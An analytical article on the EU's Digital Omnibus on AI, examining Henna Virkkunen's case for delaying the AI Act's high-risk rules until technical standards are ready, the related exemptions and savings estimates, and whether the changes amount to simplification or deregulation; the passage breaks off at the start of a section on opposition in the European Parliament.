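# Henna Virkkunen's defence of the Digital Omnibus and its delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

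## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the delay proposed in November 2025

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest requirements are for AI systems that can affect people's safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps guide a surgical robot. Companies were due to start meeting those requirements on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying that date by up to 16 months in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, passed an altered version on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

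Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the delay as a way to make the Act work and denied that the Commission was backing down from its rules. She held three ministerial posts in Finland and sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024, according to her European Commission profile, *Henna Virkkunen*. Since 1 December 2024 she has been the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, a portfolio that includes AI policy, as heise online's *New EU Commission* reported when she was nominated.

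### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes. The Act bans practices at the highest level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight such bans took effect in February 2025. Most AI systems belong to the lowest level and carry no special duties; CMS, a law firm, gives spam filters and video games as examples. Limited-risk systems, one level up, mainly carry transparency duties. Providers of image generators, for instance, must mark the output as artificial. The high-risk level is between limited risk and the bans. Companies may sell high-risk systems only under strict conditions.

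The European Commission's *Article 6* contains the legal text, which sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. Under the first, the system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one. The product must also require an assessment by an outside body before sale.

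A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists sensitive areas such as employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. It covers CV-sorting, exam-scoring and credit-scoring software, whether or not the software is part of a physical product.

Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. It applies if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares an assessment. A tool that sorts the documents in a job application by type would probably qualify. The Act treats every Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk, so a tool that profiles the applicants cannot be exempt. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, decides for itself whether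 the exemption applies. Under the original Act, it had to document that decision and enter the system in a public EU database.

According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, providers of high-risk systems must continuously identify and reduce risks, and use training and test data that are relevant, representative and of high quality. They must also write technical documentation, build the system to record logs automatically, keep those logs for at least six months, and meet requirements on human oversight and robustness. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* reproduces the formal requirements to run a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment before sale, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU law. If the system later turns out not to meet the requirements, the provider must correct it.

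A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the requirements. An outside organisation, called a "notified body", carries it out for many products in Annex I. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body. Providers of other Annex III systems do the assessment themselves.

Article 113 of the AI Act, reprinted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), originally set different dates for the two groups. Annex III systems fell under the general date of application, 2 August 2026, while providers of Annex I systems had until 2 August 2027.

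### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are deliberately broad. It requires a provider's data to be representative, but doesn't specify how to measure this or what result is good enough. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU product law has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards.

The Commission first requests such a standard. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, lead the drafting for the AI Act, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The Commission then reviews the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. This publication gives the standard its legal effect, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

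That effect is a "presumption of conformity". Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies need not use the standard, but a company that goes without one must work out for itself what the law requires and then persuade an authority or a notified body that its interpretation is correct.

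Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed standards, or an official substitute, for all of the AI Act's requirements. Otherwise it has to pay for an outside assessment.

The official substitute is a set of "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself under the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 41*. These also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission can issue guidelines explaining how it reads the law, but they carry no such presumption.

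In November 2025 companies had no harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements because drafting had run late. Several member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission based its proposal on these delays.

### How the delay would have worked

In EU lawmaking, an omnibus is a package of proposals that amends several laws at once, usually in one policy area. The European Commission presented twelve between January 2025 and June 2026, on subjects from farm policy to defence, as part of a drive to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The digital omnibus, the seventh, consisted of two bills, one on the AI Act and one on data and cybersecurity law. The Commission presented them with a data strategy and a plan for digital "business wallets".

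Parliament and Council must agree on each bill in the omnibus as they would on any other, and either can amend it. The bills can also move at different speeds, and the AI bill became law in July 2026 while the data bill was still under negotiation. Until the AI bill passed, the high-risk rules were still due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission therefore asked for the bill's changes to take effect three days after publication, "as a matter of urgency".

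The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply 6 months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems.

A backstop limited the wait. If the Commission had taken no decision, or had taken it too late, the rules would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers later kept these two latest dates as the actual start dates. In the proposal, the rules for each group would start on whichever came first:

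- Annex III: the decision plus 6 months, or 2 December 2027
- Annex I: the decision plus 12 months, or 2 August 2028

Two invented decision dates show the difference.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules apply from | Annex I rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission decided in March, both transition periods would end before the latest dates, so the rules would apply when those periods ended. That would be about 13 months later than the original Act provided for Annex III systems and about 7 months later for Annex I systems. If it decided in September, the transition periods would run to 1 March 2028 and 1 September 2028. The latest dates would apply instead because they come first, leaving companies only three months between the decision and the start of the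 Annex III rules. To affect the Annex III date, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027, and to affect the Annex I date, before 2 August 2027.

The 16-month delay cited in much of the publicity is the maximum for Annex III systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The maximum for Annex I systems is 12 months. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission wrote that companies would have to apply the rules only once standards and support tools were in place, and that this "gives them up to 16 months to comply". That figure combines the wait for the Commission to confirm that the tools were ready with the time to comply afterwards. Providers of Annex III systems would have had at most six months after that confirmation.

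The proposal also gave the Commission considerable discretion over when support was adequate. According to the clause's explanatory recital, the support measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The wording did not require a complete set of standards, so the Commission could have started the countdown to the rules taking effect once common specifications and guidelines were available, or waited until the standards were finished, subject only to the latest dates.

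Delaying the high-risk rules would let more systems avoid them even after the delay ends. The rules exempt systems already on the market at the start date, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. The Commission proposed to clarify that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that had lawfully sold one unit before the start date could keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. For example, if a company first sold a CV-sorting program to private employers in October 2027, the program would have to comply from its first sale under the original timetable. With a start date of 2 December 2027, it would not, and the company could keep selling it as long as the design stayed essentially the same. Systems for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which the proposal left unchanged.

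### The other proposed changes to the AI Act

The delay was one of several proposed changes. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, summarises the others, and the table gives the main ones. Some concern "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) but have no more than about 750 employees. According to the European Commission's *Digital Package*, a set of questions and answers, 8,250 companies would benefit from these changes. There is a separate dispute over whether any of the proposed changes weakens the Act's protection.

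| Subject | Original AI Act | Proposal of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Providers, and organisations that use AI systems, must ensure that their staff understand AI well enough | The Commission and member states encourage them to do so; training duties for users of high-risk systems remain |
| Registration | A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must enter it in the EU database | No registration; the provider documents its reasoning and shows it to authorities on request |
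| Small mid-caps | Simplified documentation and lower ceilings on fines for SMEs only | The same treatment for small mid-caps |
| AI Office (a Commission department) | Shares supervision of AI systems with national authorities | Sole supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except in Annex I products, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines |
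| Bias detection | Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias | Providers and users of all AI systems and models may do so, under safeguards |
| Sandboxes (supervised test environments) and real-world testing | National sandboxes; testing outside them for Annex III systems | An additional EU-level sandbox from 2028; testing outside sandboxes also for Annex I systems |
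| Marking AI-generated content | Providers must make output detectable as artificial from 2 August 2026 | Systems on the market before that date get until 2 February 2027 |

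## Virkkunen's argument that the rules should wait for technical standards

### How her position changed

At her confirmation hearing on 12 November 2024, Virkkunen told MEPs she would see the AI Act "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation", in a transparent and predictable way, according to the European Parliament's transcript, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024). She also wanted to cut red tape, and noted that many EU digital laws would come up for review during her term. Her opening statement did not connect the two.

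Within a year she was planning to amend the Act. In her progress report for January to July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), she announced "targeted adjustments" so that the Act would work well from the start. She singled out national enforcement as a problem. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and many were late, which she called "a serious concern". Her account of the Act's implementation did not mention standards, although the standards bodies had missed their first deadline that April.

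By November, standards were her main reason. *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, by Kroet, reports an interview she gave Euronews on 11 November 2025 at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. She said the next stage of the Act was due in August 2026, but the standards, which "need to be ready one year before the next phase", did not exist yet. The Commission was therefore considering how to give industry legal certainty without them. She would not say whether this meant pausing any of the rules, but said the Commission was still "very committed to the main principles" of the Act.

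The Commission proposed the delay eight days later. In its questions and answers on the package, the European Commission gave the same reason.

Virkkunen defended the proposal in Parliament on 25 November (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2025, item 16). "This is not about backing down from these rules", she told MEPs. She said the aim was to have "support tools, like standards, specifications and guidelines" in place before the high-risk rules applied. The Partei des Fortschritts, a German political party, reproduces her speeches on its website.

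When Virkkunen closed the debate an hour later, she gave a broader reason for the whole package, citing Europe's "innovation gap" and the Draghi report, a 2024 study of EU competitiveness by the former central banker Mario Draghi. An innovation gap could justify weaker rules or a delay of any length, while missing standards can justify a delay only until they arrive. Her claim that the Commission was not backing down therefore depends on the argument about standards.

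That argument has four steps, though she never listed them in this form:

1. Companies need standards to comply with the high-risk rules.
2. The standards will not be ready in time.
3. Applying the rules without standards leaves companies unsure what the law requires.
4. A delay tied to the standards' readiness solves this.

### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC draft the AI Act's standards in a shared committee of experts, Joint Technical Committee 21. The Commission set them two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's research service, and they later set a target of their own.

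| Due | Who set the date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Commission, in its request of May 2023 | Missed |
| August 2025 | The Commission, in a revised request of June 2025 | Missed |
| Last quarter of 2026 | CEN and CENELEC, in October 2025 | One standard in legal effect by 21 October 2026, the rest still in development |

Virkkunen was right that the standards would not be ready. A month before the Commission proposed the delay, the standards bodies had announced a target later than August 2026. Their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". These included asking the committee to form a small group of experts already involved in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

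The committee met in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, the week of the proposal. Commission officials pressed it for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Some drafts were much further along than others.

The Commission's own timetable probably contributed to the delay. It requested the standards in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. The final text appeared only in July 2024, so the committee spent its first 14 months working on standards for a law that could still change. It then had nine months until the first deadline. The Commission revised its request only in June 2025, after that deadline had passed, and allowed only about two more months.

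The Commission has since treated the slow drafting of standards as a problem beyond AI. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the whole European standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies a larger role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### The standards and guidelines in late 2026

The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider must have for developing its AI systems and keeping them in line with the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the high-risk rules had applied from 2 August 2026 as first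 planned, companies would have started with one published standard and no presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 applies to every sector and belongs to a larger set of standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. It covers risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but as parts of a company's procedures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The other standards in the set were still unfinished in October. A company that sells CV-sorting software can now follow an official standard for organising its checks on training data, but it still has no harmonised standard devoted to the data itself.

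Virkkunen argued that standards should be ready a year before the rules apply. The law adopted in 2026 sets 2 December 2027 as the start for Annex III systems, so their standards should have been ready by 2 December 2026. EN 18286 was ready seven weeks before that date. For the other standards, even CEN and CENELEC's own target may be too late. If those standards are finished at the end of December and the Commission takes three months to review and publish them, as it did with EN 18286, they will take effect around the end of March 2027. Companies would then have about eight months to apply them before the rules start. Companies with Annex I systems would have longer, because the rules for those systems start in August 2028.

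The Commission has also been late with its own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A company needs to know this before it can decide whether the standards matter to it. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and then a second one, according to the FoxxeLabs news post *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time*. By mid-June it had released a draft, which the law firm Arthur Cox describes in *EU AI Act* (2026). The draft explains, among other things, the thresholds for high-risk status and how human oversight affects a system's classification. It is unclear whether the Commission has since published a final version.

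Of the three tools Virkkunen named in Parliament, only standards depend on outside bodies. The Commission itself writes the guidelines and the common specifications, which are the official substitute for standards. Her argument therefore made the start of the rules depend partly on how quickly her own institution worked. When she spoke, the Commission still had more than two months until its February deadline for the guidelines.

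### Whether companies can comply without standards

The simplest objection to waiting for harmonised standards is that they are voluntary. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the European Union presentation circulated to national governments, says companies "can" use them. The claim that companies need standards to comply is therefore false if taken literally.

The argument is more plausible as a claim about cost and risk. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". That is a weaker claim than saying companies cannot comply without them. The companies interviewed also had an interest in the answer. One was Mistral, the French AI developer, whose chief executive was among the leaders of more than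 40 European companies who asked in 2025 for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, as Kroet reports.

How much a company needs standards depends on what it sells. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products with or without standards. But some manufacturers of Annex I products have to pay for an outside assessment that they could avoid if the AI standards were available.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest for those manufacturers, yet the Commission proposed a longer maximum delay for Annex III systems. This is partly because the rules for Annex I systems were originally due a year later, so the standards bodies already had more time to prepare for them.

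Companies that assess themselves still face legal uncertainty. Suppose a company trains hiring software on job applications its customers have received, and concludes that the data are representative. An authority might later decide that the data should have reflected everyone qualified for the jobs. The company would then have to change the software, and might be fined, because it had guessed wrong about what "representative" means in the law. A standard that settled the point would remove much of that risk. Virkkunen told MEPs that very large companies can cope with administrative burdens and smaller ones cannot, and an unclear legal duty probably costs more for a company without a legal department.

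Parliament and the Council accepted a version of this reasoning. According to the second recital of the law they adopted, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and late national arrangements for enforcement and assessment had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Late standards were therefore only part of the reason for postponement. A company that needs a notified body, for example, also needs its government to have approved one.

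### Other ways to reduce the uncertainty

According to Kroet, drafts that circulated before the proposal included a different remedy, a one-year grace period under which national authorities could have imposed fines only from August 2027. The obligations would still have applied from August 2026, so a job applicant would have had the Act's protection on paper from that date. But companies would have had to comply without standards, which the delay was meant to prevent. A company unsure whether its data were representative, for example, would still have had to guess.

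The Commission could also have written common specifications. Article 41 of the Act allows this if the standards bodies miss the deadline in a request and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable period. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines by the end of August 2025. Whether the second condition was met is debatable, because CEN and CENELEC then promised the standards for late 2026, which was a definite date but fell after the rules were due to apply.

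Specifications would also have taken time to write, and the Commission would have needed answers to the same technical questions that were delaying the committee. But it could have begun work on the specifications when the first deadline passed in April 2025, 16 months before the rules were due to apply. Virkkunen explains why companies needed official technical guidance, but not why they had to wait for CEN and CENELEC to provide it.

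Waiting for these two organisations also gives private bodies influence over when a public law takes effect. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about the transparency rules that apply to the two organisations and the range of experts on the AI committee, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the two organisations develop AI standards. Under the proposal, slow drafting could have postponed obligations for the whole industry, including any company with experts on the committee, although the latest dates limited how much anyone could gain from this.

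### Whether a movable start date would have helped

The delay would also have been unfair to companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026. They would have competed for up to 16 more months with rivals that had spent nothing. Some of those rivals could have used the time to launch systems that would stay exempt from the rules.

Virkkunen called EU regulation "a global trust mark" in her speech and said it should be a competitive advantage. A company that was ready early could have advertised its readiness, and its work would still have counted once the rules applied. But without harmonised standards it had no official benchmark, so customers would have struggled to tell its claim from a competitor's. If Virkkunen was right that companies could not realistically finish without standards, few would have been fully ready. The delay would then have been unfair mainly to those that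 had started early and paid for their own interpretation of the law.

The movable date was also hard to reconcile with the aim of legal certainty. Two days after the proposal, *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), published by SCL, a British society for technology law, warned that the package could make the rules more complex, "particularly with the uncertain timing" of the rules on high-risk systems. A company planning to launch an exam-scoring tool in October 2027 could not have known in early 2026 whether the high-risk rules would apply by then.

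The European Commission answered that this flexibility "has an end date". Companies could have planned for the latest date, and the rules would not have started earlier without six months' notice for Annex III systems or twelve for Annex I, so the uncertainty was limited. But the six months for Annex III systems was half the time Virkkunen had said in Lisbon that companies needed. Companies could have made up some of the difference by starting work when CEN and CENELEC published each standard, before the Commission's decision. If the standards had not been ready by the latest date, the rules would have applied without them, which the delay was meant to prevent.

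Parliament and the Council later replaced the movable date with fixed ones, so companies now know when the rules will start. But the change removed the link to readiness, the part of the proposal that followed most directly from Virkkunen's argument. The rules for Annex III systems will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the remaining standards are unfinished.

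## Whether the changes are simplification or deregulation

Defending the digital package in Parliament on 25 November 2025, Virkkunen said the EU should "get rid of regulatory clutter" and denied that the Commission was undermining its existing digital rules, according to the copy of her speech published by Partei des Fortschritts. She didn't use the word "deregulation" in either of her speeches that day. Critics in Parliament's civil liberties committee called the package a "deregulation initiative", according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*.

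Simplification makes an obligation clearer or cheaper to meet without reducing the protection it gives people, while deregulation removes the obligation or reduces that protection. The European Commission set itself much the same test in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the AI bill, where it promised to cut burdens "without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". Deregulation can still be a good idea if the protection it removes was worth less than it cost, but Virkkunen didn't defend the package on that ground.

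### AI literacy, registration and the other smaller changes

The clearest simplification is the shorter technical documentation for small mid-caps. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Commission must draw up a simplified form, and notified bodies must accept it. A company that uses the form must still show that its system meets every requirement.

Small mid-caps also get a lower ceiling on fines, which is harder to call simplification because it reduces the penalty for a breach without changing the company's duties. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the limit is now whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €100 million could originally have been fined up to €15 million, and now faces €3 million at most. The higher ceiling still applies if it breaks one of the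 Act's bans.

The proposal to end registration of exempt systems failed the Commission's own test for simplification. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that registration takes about two and a half hours and costs a company €100. Ending it would have saved companies that time and money, but the public would have lost a list of the companies that had exempted themselves. Authorities could still have asked a provider for its reasoning, but only if they knew the system existed. Parliament and the Council's version is simplification, because it cuts two items from the information that providers must enter but keeps the duty to register, which they called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

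The Commission's proposal would have removed companies' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Commission officials argued that companies train their staff anyway, and estimated that the duty costs a company up to €1,000 a year on top of its voluntary training. They didn't separate the cost of extra training from the cost of paperwork, and only cutting the paperwork would save money without leaving staff with less training. The adopted law requires companies to "take measures to support" AI literacy, but says they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This is weaker than the original duty but much stronger than the Commission's proposal.

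Giving the AI Office sole supervision of some systems removes no duty from companies. Whether it reduces protection depends on how well the office does the job. The officials expected it to supervise at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models, up to 100 more embedded in large platforms, and hundreds of smaller ones. They estimated that this would take about 50 enforcement staff, compared with at least 117 if national authorities did it. A central office avoids duplication because companies usually release these systems in every member state at once, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a problem. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*, saw the change mainly as an attempt by the Commission to gain power over enforcement.

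### What people lose through the delay

The delay is the hardest change to classify because it postpones the Act's high-risk duties without removing any of them. On that basis, the Commission told Parliament and the Council that its proposal was "not expected to modify the impact" of the Act on fundamental rights. Its officials were less categorical in the staff document, where they wrote that the new timetable "could delay the attainment of the positive effects" on those rights. They judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely expensive.

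The officials' account is more accurate. Someone who applies for a job in September 2026 might be rejected because software ranks her too low. The original timetable would have required the software's provider to examine the training data for bias and design the software so that a person could oversee it, but the new one delays these duties until December 2027. Data protection and equality law still protect her, but she would usually have to discover the problem herself.

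She probably loses less than the length of the delay suggests. In September 2026 the provider would have had little official guidance on what the rules meant, and some countries had been slow to name an authority to enforce them. Many companies might have complied badly or not at all. Even so, a duty that companies meet imperfectly protects people more than no duty. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, recommended that the EU not slow down regulation of high-risk AI. It said its aim was to stop "poorly designed simplification from becoming a vehicle for deregulation", not to block the modernisation of digital law.

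For some systems the loss lasts much longer than 16 months, because the cut-off date for exempting systems already on the market moves with the start of the rules. The original *Article 111, EU AI Act* set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, and the amended article uses the new start dates.

Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool to private employers in June 2027. The tool is now exempt from the high-risk requirements, and stays exempt if the company sells it unchanged to a new customer in 2029. The exemption also covers "operators", including the employers who use the tool, so they do not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties either. The exemption has no end date for private employers, but tools designed for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

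The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the tool's design. Providers update most software often, so many exemptions may be short. But the law doesn't specify how large the change must be. The article refers to "significant changes", while under the recital explaining it, further copies are exempt "as long as the design" stays unchanged. If the company retrains its hiring tool on newer applications, it could argue the design is the same. The rule also gives the company a reason to put off improvements that would bring the tool under the Act.

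Missing standards can explain why the company couldn't comply in June 2027, but not why the same tool should still be exempt in 2029, when the standards should long have been available. Lawmakers could have delayed the rules but kept the old cut-off for the exemption, so that systems launched during the delay would have had to comply when it ended. The same law does something similar for marking AI-generated content, giving providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months but no permanent exemption.

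Retrofitting a high-risk system is more work than adding a marker to its output, and some companies would have had to withdraw products, but they would have known the date well in advance. Under the Commission's own test, the delay is therefore deregulation. It is temporary for most systems but could be permanent for those launched during the delay.

### Where the savings come from

Virkkunen told Parliament that the Digital Omnibus would save businesses "at least EUR 5 billion by 2029". Six days earlier, the European Commission had put the figure at "up to €5 billion". The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a higher estimate, up to €6.055 billion, in the Commission's supporting documents. Savings could therefore exceed €5 billion, but both Commission figures are upper estimates and don't support "at least".

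The European Commission also called the €5 billion "one-off" savings in its questions and answers. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study requested by Parliament's internal market committee, describes the figure better, as a running total to 2029, with savings of at least €1 billion a year if the proposals become law by early 2027.

Most of these savings are unrelated to the AI Act. The Commission expected simpler cookie rules to save more than €800 million a year, and exemptions for some cloud contracts to bring a one-time saving of about €1.5 billion. Its officials estimated that the AI changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Three full years at the higher figure would come to only €1.3 billion.

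| Proposed change to the AI Act | How Commission officials calculated the saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 222,750 companies using AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay of the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs | €68–204 million |
| AI Office supervision | 62 fewer public employees × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
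| Registration | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

AI literacy and the delay, the two changes that can most plausibly be called deregulation, account for about 98% of the total. The shorter paperwork for small mid-caps, which fits Virkkunen's description best, accounts for less than 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to her, because the officials left out several other simplifications for which they found no reliable data. One of these lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest.

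Press coverage made the paperwork savings look larger than the officials' estimate. Eunews (2025) reported that relief for smaller companies, including simpler documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. The officials' figure for small mid-caps was €2.5 million. Adding the €222.75 million from AI literacy gives €225.25 million, almost exactly the sum Eunews reported.

The estimates are rough. The 34% in the calculation for the delay comes from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early for the Act. Of the respondents, 20% expected their costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The others gave no figure. Taking 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the other two gives an average of 34%, but only if everyone who gave no figure counts as expecting no increase. Among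 those who gave a figure, the average would be about 57%. The delay could therefore save more than the officials estimated, although companies facing new rules have a reason to overstate their costs.

The figure of 1,250 small mid-caps looks too high. The officials started with 38,000 such companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that about 10% of the developers fall under the Act's requirements. Those assumptions give about 520 companies.

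The largest estimated saving, €222.75 million a year, also depended on a change to companies' AI literacy duty that lawmakers didn't fully accept. Companies must still support AI literacy, so they will probably save less than that.

### Whether the changes help small companies

Virkkunen defended the package largely by arguing that smaller companies could not carry burdens that very large ones could. The German AI Association agreed and welcomed the AI bill as a necessary step to relieve startups and other smaller companies of disproportionate burdens. It cited the €5 billion as a sign of the problem's size, although most of that sum comes from the other bill.

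Rules are probably a heavier burden for small companies. A provider has to write technical documentation however many customers it has, and a large company can spread the cost over more sales. In a Commission consultation in spring 2025, 52 AI developers named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as a major obstacle, particularly for smaller companies.

Most of the AI changes don't single out small companies. The delay applies equally to startups and multinationals. Large companies have more staff to train, so they save more when the AI literacy duty is relaxed. The change in supervision mainly affects companies that build their own general-purpose models or run very large platforms. Commission officials wrote that the savings across the package apply to companies of all sizes "without discrimination". Small companies may still gain more in proportion to their size.

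The measures that do target smaller companies are modest. The Commission says 8,250 companies would benefit, a figure that appears to combine about 7,000 small and medium-sized companies that could use the simpler quality management system with the 1,250 small mid-caps. The officials gave no figure for what the first group would save. Their largest itemised saving for smaller companies, €588 million, came from the other bill's lighter rules on cloud and other data processing services.

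Virkkunen also cited the Draghi report and Europe's "innovation gap" to justify the package. The direct savings are too small to narrow that gap much. The EU's information and communications technology sector added €791 billion in value in 2022, and the highest estimate of savings from the AI changes is about 0.05% of that. Her argument would have to rest on indirect effects, such as companies launching products sooner or investors worrying less about regulation. These could matter far more than administrative costs, but the Commission didn't estimate them.

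The consultations also suggest that amending the law was not always the best remedy. Businesses and others repeatedly told the Commission that they often needed clarity about how the rules apply more than different rules. The Commission can provide that clarity through guidelines, without reducing anyone's protection or waiting for Parliament and the Council.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission usually publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing policy options and their likely effects, but it did not do so here. It said the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no options it could meaningfully compare. It relied instead on the staff document, its own analysis and several rounds of consultation. The last general round, in September and October 2025, drew 513 responses, and a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies drew 106.

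The claim that there were no options is hard to accept. Parliament and the Council settled on a middle option for both registration and AI literacy, and the Commission itself had considered a grace period for fines before choosing the delay. An impact assessment could have compared these options and tested whether the delay required a longer exemption for systems already on the market.

The staff document was a weaker substitute because officials estimated how much companies would save from the delay, but not how many people would go without protection or how many systems would stay exempt. Without those numbers, nobody can check their judgement that the delay was proportionate.

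Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė also asked for better evidence, recommending that Parliament require a clearer justification for each major amendment, including who would gain and lose. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation” of digital simplification* presented their work as proof of the critics' case. Their summary is more cautious, describing some measures as streamlining and others as a "more substantive recalibration of existing safeguards". It places the proposed changes to data protection law at the centre of the deregulation debate. On AI literacy, they warn that a softer duty may weaken practice if companies give training a lower priority.

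The study also raises concerns about letting more companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias. This change is hard to classify as simplification or deregulation because it sets protection from bias against protection of personal data. A lender that knows its applicants' ethnicity can check whether its software treats them equally, but the applicants must trust the lender with that information. The adopted law allows such use only where strictly necessary and requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

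The Commission had also planned a broader review of how its digital laws work together. It opened a consultation for this "digital fitness check" on the day it proposed the package, and the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the results in early 2027. Virkkunen described the omnibus as a first set of urgent measures ahead of this review. The August 2026 deadline made the delay urgent, but it doesn't explain the hurry to change the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025.

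## Opposition in the European Parliament and the law adopted in July 2026

### The political groups in November 2025

MEPs sit in political groups, none of which has a majority. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen relies mainly on three: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew Europe. A draft of the digital package leaked on 6 November 2025, and within a week members of two of these groups wrote to the Commission to object.

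In a letter to Virkkunen that became public on 11 November, the Socialists rejected any reopening of the AI Act before it fully applied. Stieffatre's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms* quotes them as saying it would be "irresponsible to lower the level of protection" while AI systems were causing serious problems.

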